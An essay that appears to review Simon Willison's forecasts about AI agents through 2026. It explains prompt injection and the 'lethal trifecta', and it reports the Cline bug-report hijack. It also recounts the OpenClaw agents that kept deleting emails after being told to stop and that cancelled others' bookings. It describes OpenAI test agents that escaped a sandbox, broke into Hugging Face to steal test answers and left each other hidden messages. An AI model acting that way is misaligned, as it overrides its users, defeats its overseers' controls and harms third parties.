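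Whether agents "happened" in 2025 depends on what the word means. That September, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) adopted the definition he has used since, that an agent is an LLM that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model requests an action, the software around it carries it out and returns the result, and the loop continues until the model reaches the goal. He considered requiring that a user set the goal, but decided against it because one agent can set goals for another. He didn't require long-term memory either, because a developer can add it as a tool.

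This definition describes how an agent works, unlike most others, which describe the job it does. In October 2025 Willison added one of those others to his collection, OpenAI's definition of an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". Business people often use "agent" to mean a replacement for a member of staff. Willison disliked that meaning most and considered it science fiction, because he thought an AI agent could not take responsibility for a decision or learn from a mistake as a person can.

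| Meaning of "agent" | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| A model that runs tools in a loop | Very useful for code and search |
| An assistant that acts and spends money for its user | Early browser agents, slow and unreliable |
| A replacement for an employee | Still science fiction, in Willison's view |

Code Interpreter already ran a tool in a loop in early 2023, so agents, by the definition Willison chose, existed before he first wrote that he had seen few of them in use. His scepticism only makes sense if it was about assistants that act for their users. The big change in 2025 was in the quality of agents. Willison dates the turning point to November, when coding agents went from "often-work" to "mostly-work" and he no longer had to spend most of his time fixing their mistakes.

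### Was the forecast wrong?

In the 2025 review, Willison called himself "half right", since the magical assistant of the film *Her* had not appeared but agents in the narrower sense were extraordinarily useful. Five days later he was harsher, writing in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT* (Willison, 2026), a short post announcing his return to the podcast, that with hindsight he "did very badly". He gave no reasons, but only the one-year predictions had come due by then, and both were about agents.

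That verdict is too hard on him. He had specified which kind of agent would fail, and it did not succeed in 2025. The two categories that did succeed, coding and search, were the ones he had exempted. He deserves only modest credit for this, since he exempted them because the products already worked. His real mistake was underestimating the scale of agents' success. He had expected the results to disappoint most people who were excited about agents, and he did not foresee that a coding agent would reach a billion-dollar revenue rate before the end of the year.

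Willison's reasoning held up less well than his forecast. Models were still gullible at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", but agents spread anyway. An agent can therefore be useful even when its model is gullible, which he had all but ruled out in his 2023 argument.

Willison had assumed that agents had to be hard to fool to be useful. Agents became useful in coding and research despite being gullible, because other checks catch many of their errors before they do much harm. A programmer can run tests and discard a bad version, and the reader of a research report can open the pages it cites. Someone who sends an assistant to buy a flight has no comparable test, and the money may be gone by the time they notice a mistake. So gullibility still limits how much people can safely delegate without checking.

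### OpenClaw and the assistants of 2026

The kind of assistant he had predicted would fail arrived almost as soon as the forecast period ended. OpenClaw, a free program by the developer Peter Steinberger, runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps and can carry out tasks on a schedule. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes an agent that installs software, makes calls and manages its user's digital life. Willison traced the project to 24 November 2025, when it was a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. By 19 December Steinberger called it a "Personal AI Assistant", and by mid-February 196,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

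One early user, AJ Stuyvenberg, had his assistant buy a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. Willison (2026) cited the purchase in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* as an example of the value people were getting from OpenClaw by ignoring the risks. This is a single anecdote, but it is very close to what he had predicted would not happen, since the assistant negotiated a large purchase with sellers who had an incentive to mislead it.

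OpenClaw became famous a few weeks too late to refute the forecast for 2025. But it is evidence against Willison's claim that no model released that year would be reliable enough, since at least some of the early assistants ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The strength of that evidence depends on what "reliable enough" means, because OpenClaw also went badly wrong.

Willison collected several cases. In February 2026 Summer Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to condense the conversation to make room, and it lost her instruction in the process. It began deleting emails and kept going when she messaged it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to her computer. In August an OpenClaw agent found that an Australian gym's booking site let anyone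 cancel other people's reservations. It tried this on the first person on a waiting list, which moved its user from fourth place to third.

These failures came from a lost instruction and bad judgment, not from anyone tricking the agent, though Willison had considered gullibility the more important obstacle. On 30 January he wrote that he had not been brave enough to install OpenClaw, but two days later he had it running in Docker, which keeps a program separate from the rest of the computer. He was convinced that people wanted such an assistant, and that the big question was whether anyone could build a safe one.

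The early enthusiasm faded within months, according to *The AI Assistant Wars* (Siegler, 2026). In June, *OpenClaw reveals iOS and Android mobile apps at last* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenClaw's phone apps had received poor first reviews. By then OpenClaw had shown larger companies that there was demand. On 8 September Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Muse can book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. Two weeks later its popularity was growing fast, according to *Meta’s Muse AI is exploding in popularity* (Herrera, 2026), and it had drawn a backlash from Amazon. OpenAI announced its own assistants, called Dots, on 29 September.

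Both companies built in safeguards where a mistake would do the most harm. *OpenAI fights Muse with Dots* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Dots ask the user before they change a password, permanently delete data or install software. According to *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026), Muse waits for authorization before it carries out a plan, and a separate agent called Sentinel watches for actions the user has not approved. These safeguards work around the agents' gullibility but don't remove it. A user can still approve a bad purchase after reading a misleading summary, and a trick that fools the first model may also fool the second.

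The travel agent kind of assistant has therefore become a product without the cure for gullibility that Willison thought it needed. It is less certain that it works well enough to keep its users. The launch reports describe what Muse and Dots are meant to do but give no figures for how often they succeed. Siegler thinks people will at least try these assistants but will keep them only if they stay useful, for instance by saving money.

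### The longer forecasts

The deadlines for the other predictions of January 2025 have not yet passed. Willison expected that by January 2028 someone would win a Pulitzer Prize for investigative reporting done with some help from generative AI. He also expected stronger privacy laws, from US states or other countries because he had little hope that Congress would act. For 2031, he made an optimistic prediction that artists would make great work with AI tools and a pessimistic one that AGI, if it arrived, would cause mass civil unrest. On the podcast he had also said that a film made with generative AI tools would win an Oscar within six years. He then learned that a member of the visual effects team on *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, which had already won seven Oscars, had used AI tools from Runway.

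## The review of 2025 and its test in 2026

Several judgments in the 2025 review were specific enough to test in 2026, and Willison added more a week later. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026), he expected four things within a year: it would become undeniable that LLMs write good code; developers would solve sandboxing; coding agents would have a "Challenger disaster"; and New Zealand's kākāpō parrots would have an outstanding breeding season. The podcast also included a joke prediction that the Pope would comment on the economic impact of LLMs, and in May Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI. In his September 2026 talk, Willison said that with hindsight his LLM predictions were "pretty unambitious".

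### The lethal trifecta

By June 2025 Willison had been writing about prompt injection for almost three years and still found it hard to make developers take it seriously. Part of the trouble was that many people had come to use the term for jailbreaking, talking a model into saying something its maker forbids, and they saw little harm in that. So he coined a second term, the "lethal trifecta", for an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He chose a name whose meaning nobody could guess, so that people would have to look it up.

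Each of the three abilities is useful and fairly safe alone. Suppose an agent can read its user's email, open the user's documents and send messages. A stranger emails the user instructions to find a certain document and forward it. The model receives both the user's request and the stranger's email as text, and has no reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow. If it follows the stranger's, the agent uses the user's access to fetch the document and sends it to the stranger, who doesn't need a password.

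Taking away any one of the abilities blocks this kind of theft, so developers can check a design without judging how easily its model is fooled. But the test covers only theft, and an agent that cannot send anything out may still delete files. The test is also hard to pass, because many of the most useful agents need all three abilities. A coding agent typically has access to source code and passwords, reads web pages and bug reports written by strangers, and uses the internet to download software.

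### Running agents without approval

Most coding agents ask the user to confirm almost every action. Users can turn off these confirmations, a setting programmers call YOLO mode ("you only live once"). Willison found that an agent without them feels like a completely different product. He admitted in the 2025 review that he runs agents this way all the time despite knowing the risks, and wrote that the problem was that it hadn't harmed him yet.

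He took the explanation from an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which Willison (2025) recommended in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her work on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because of a faulty rubber seal called an O-ring. Engineers had known about the fault for years, but NASA had stopped taking it seriously after many successful launches. Rehberger argued that people who run AI systems in insecure ways, and get away with it, are heading for a similar disaster.

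Personal experience is a poor guide to the risk of unsupervised runs. If one run in a thousand ends badly, someone who has done 200 has an 82% chance of never having had an accident, and could easily conclude that the practice is safe. But among 10,000 people who have each done 200 runs, about 1,800 would have had at least one accident. The true rate is unknown, and it could rise suddenly if attackers took more interest in coding agents.

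More capable models can also do more damage. In June 2026 Willison (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar in one of his programs, asked it to find the cause and walked away. When he returned, the agent was opening windows in his browsers. It then wrote test pages, altered the program to simulate a key press, and ran a small web server to collect measurements. The session cost about $12 and produced a two-line fix. The agent did nothing malicious, but he was alarmed by how far such an agent could go if hidden instructions took it over. He called running coding agents outside a sandbox his "top contender" for a Challenger disaster.

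### Did the disaster happen?

The worst case Willison described in January was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. A prompt injection would take over someone's coding agent, which would then add the attack to any software packages that person published, spreading it to everyone who installed them. He admitted that every six months he predicted a headline-grabbing attack, and that none had happened.

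Something similar happened on a small scale in February 2026 to Cline, a popular coding agent. Its developers used an AI model to sort incoming bug reports, which anyone could submit. The security researcher Adnan Khan had warned them that instructions hidden in a report could hijack the model and expose the credentials for publishing new versions. They had not fully fixed the flaw when an attacker used stolen credentials to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed the assistant OpenClaw on users' computers. About 4,000 people downloaded it in the eight hours before the developers withdrew it.

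Cline's case had the cause Willison predicted and followed the route through published packages, but it did not have the consequences he predicted. The added program was legitimate software, it did not spread further, and nobody reported large losses. The case is best seen as a near miss, because an attacker with worse intentions could have put something destructive in the same place.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was far more serious. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on cybersecurity tasks with its guardrails turned off. According to Willison's collected posts, agents running the model escaped from their sandbox through an unknown flaw in software they were allowed to use, then spent five days inside Hugging Face's systems, until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*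 called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* quotes an OpenAI statement describing it as "an unprecedented incident".

According to Willison, the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test instead of solving it. Hugging Face's staff noted that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, and that the main difference was the agents' speed. Some agents also left messages for one another in file names on a server that supplied them with software.

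In August Willison suggested that OpenAI could have missed this because it happened during a training run, a detail in the company's own timeline. In reinforcement learning a company may set a model thousands of tasks in parallel, so a few agents leaving each other messages would be easy to overlook. Developers also add most safety training later, which would explain why nothing restrained the agents. He stressed that he knew little about how such training works in practice.

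The incident involved no prompt injection or outside hijacking, and the agents were not working on a programmer's laptop with the confirmations turned off. It therefore doesn't fulfil Willison's prediction, although it fits Rehberger's wider warning about organisations that relax their precautions. Willison later reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing code written in the Ruby language, in May. If anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time, the resemblance to the O-ring case would be close. In August, Willison (2026) noted that a model from Meta had also hacked another company during testing.

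Willison agrees that his forecast has not come true. He returned to the January predictions on the podcast in late July, but gave no verdict in his note on that episode, *Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026). In September he said there had been a lot of noise about agent security, but that the exact disaster he predicted, with hijacked coding agents doing real economic damage, "hasn't really played out".

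### Sandboxing

A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can run without reaching the rest of the computer. Willison predicted that developers would solve sandboxing in 2026, meaning that he would never again have to run a stranger's code on his own devices outside a sandbox. Several forms of the technology already existed. In a guide that Willison recommended in January, Luis Cardoso distinguishes containers, which share the core of the computer's operating system, from small virtual machines, which have their own, and from systems such as WebAssembly, which confine code inside another program. Willison thought the technology mostly lacked a design convenient enough for everyday use.

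Developers worked on the problem. Willison counted about 40 sessions on sandboxing or agent security among the 277 at his September conference, and he built a sandbox for Python code himself. But in the talk he said only that people were putting a lot of effort into it. He had been running Fable outside a sandbox in June, five months after predicting the problem would be solved.

The Hugging Face break-in also showed that containing an agent that keeps searching for a way out is much harder than containing a careless script, particularly since a coding agent needs some connection to the outside to download software. The security expert Thomas Ptacek argued that even an open-weight model from 2025, with the right tools around it, could have escaped, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports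 a further objection from Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois that OpenAI judged the risk only once, at the start of the test, when it should have judged it again each time the agents gained a new ability. On this view, a better sandbox would not be enough unless someone also monitored the agents inside it.

### Local models and the Model Context Protocol

Security was one reason to want an agent that runs entirely on the user's machine. In the 2025 review, however, Willison wrote that he had not yet tried a local model he would trust to run a coding agent. Such a model has to call tools correctly dozens or hundreds of times in a row as the conversation grows. He hoped that one of the open-weight models of 2026 might do this on a laptop with at least 128 gigabytes of memory.

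The new models were clearly better. Google released Gemma 4 with up to 31 billion parameters and a permissive licence. In August Willison called Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B excellent, though he complained that it wildly overthinks by default. In November he connected the Qwen model to Datasette Agent, his program for asking questions about a database. The model looked up the available tables, wrote a correct query and reported that the database held 200 code repositories and 1,889 releases.

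That took two tool calls, far fewer than hundreds. For his own programming that month, he relied heavily on Claude Fable 5.2, which runs on Anthropic's servers. Local models can now handle short jobs with tools, but he has not switched to one for serious coding, so his judgment of 2025 still describes how he works.

He was less successful with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all added support for it within eight days in May 2025, but Willison headed his account "The (only?) year of MCP". He reasoned that an agent able to type commands can already use any program a person can run that way, so it doesn't need a special connection. He also preferred Skills, a simpler Anthropic invention. Each skill is a folder with written instructions and sometimes a few scripts.

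On 31 July 2026, Willison published a post titled *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest*. In a stateless design, a server can handle each request separately, without tracking a session. By then MCP had inspired him to build two tools, one of them for Datasette. One programmer's renewed interest is not evidence of how widely companies use the standard, but it shows that 2025 was not MCP's only year, even for him.

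### Longer tasks and closer rivals

METR measures the length of software tasks that models can handle, and Willison also doubted that this length would keep doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would grow from the five hours Claude Opus 4.5 reached in November 2025 to about 16 hours a year later. METR's first estimate for the next version, Opus 4.6, was already about 14.5 hours in February 2026. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Even so, nothing suggests the slowdown he seems to have had in mind, and if the pattern broke, it was because progress got faster.

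His claim that OpenAI had lost its lead has held up better. He had argued that Google was ahead in image generation, that many developers slightly preferred Opus 4.5 for code, and that OpenAI's main remaining advantage was the fame of ChatGPT. In his May 2026 talk, he added that the best model had changed five times in November 2025. The Artificial Analysis scores that Willison (2026) quoted on 23 October 2026 were also close.

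| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 55 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |

Within three weeks, Google had a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on general release. On 10 November Willison called it the best Gemini ever. OpenAI is still among the leaders, but no longer the undisputed leader Willison considered it in 2024.

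The table also supports his judgment that Chinese companies led in open weights. Willison had said in July that Kimi K3, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could match the best closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was not yet open when Artificial Analysis tested it, but Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November. Willison wrote that no open or soon-to-be-open model had scored so highly relative to the frontier before. A new model from the French company Mistral, also due to become open, had scored only 38 in early October. Chinese companies still led Western ones in open models and had nearly caught up with the best closed models.

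### Good code and a browser

Willison expected the argument over code quality to end within three months of January 2026. He granted that LLMs wrote garbage code in 2023 and for most of 2024. But after the releases of November and December 2025, the share of his code he wrote by hand fell below 10%.

Other experienced programmers soon reported the same change. In February Willison (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy's opinion that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". *November Inflection* (2026), published on the programmer Martin Fowler's site, describes someone who had programmed for almost four decades and wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025, without noticing at the time. Willison also reports that Max Woolf, who had been a sceptic, tried agents on harder and harder projects. Woolf began with scripts that collected YouTube data and eventually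 set out to port scikit-learn, a standard machine learning library, to another language.

In September Willison judged that "we're there now". That is fair if he means that the best agents can write good code. It doesn't follow that most AI-written code is good, and the people who have to read it have reason to complain. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, ended its rewards for reporting security flaws because the project was getting so many worthless AI-written reports. He objected to people submitting a model's output without checking it, and better models don't stop them. On the January podcast the co-host Adam Leventhal had predicted a crisis of such "slop" in open source within three years, according to Oxide and Friends' *Predictions 2026*.

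Willison's boldest coding forecast was that by 2029 someone would build a full web browser mainly with AI, and that this wouldn't surprise people. He chose a browser because it is one of the most complicated programs he can imagine, but has a huge collection of existing tests that an agent can work against.

The company Cursor had already been trying to build a browser with AI agents. Its FastRender project used thousands of them in parallel and produced about 1.6 million lines of code. A developer who goes by embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity, set out to do the same with one agent and in three days had a basic browser of 20,000 lines. Willison (2026) opened his blog in it on 27 January, three weeks after making the forecast. One image was missing, but everything else was in the right place.

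He soon made a more ambitious prediction and now expects a small team to build a production-grade browser with AI by 2029. This is much harder because a public browser has to handle millions of badly written pages and resist attackers. Ladybird, an independent browser whose developers started years before such agents existed, had its first alpha release only in November 2026.

Agents are also good at reproducing existing software. At the end of 2025 Willison had them translate two programs into other programming languages. JustHTML reads the code of web pages, and MicroQuickJS runs JavaScript. He directed the MicroQuickJS translation from his phone, and the result mostly worked, though he would not yet trust it to run code from strangers. In November 2026 he described a far larger project, in which Amazon used a swarm of agents to write an emulator of its cloud services. The project recorded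 29,684 changes in its first three weeks, or more than 1,400 a day, which is more than any team could have read closely.

All three projects had something to check the new code against, either an existing set of tests or the real service. Willison expected this to matter, and it makes the projects limited evidence about software that nobody has built before, where someone still has to decide what the program should do. He thinks that kind of work will keep software engineers employed. He predicts that nobody will be paid just to type code by January 2032, and he expects it to be clear by 2029 whether cheap software will raise or lower engineers' incomes.
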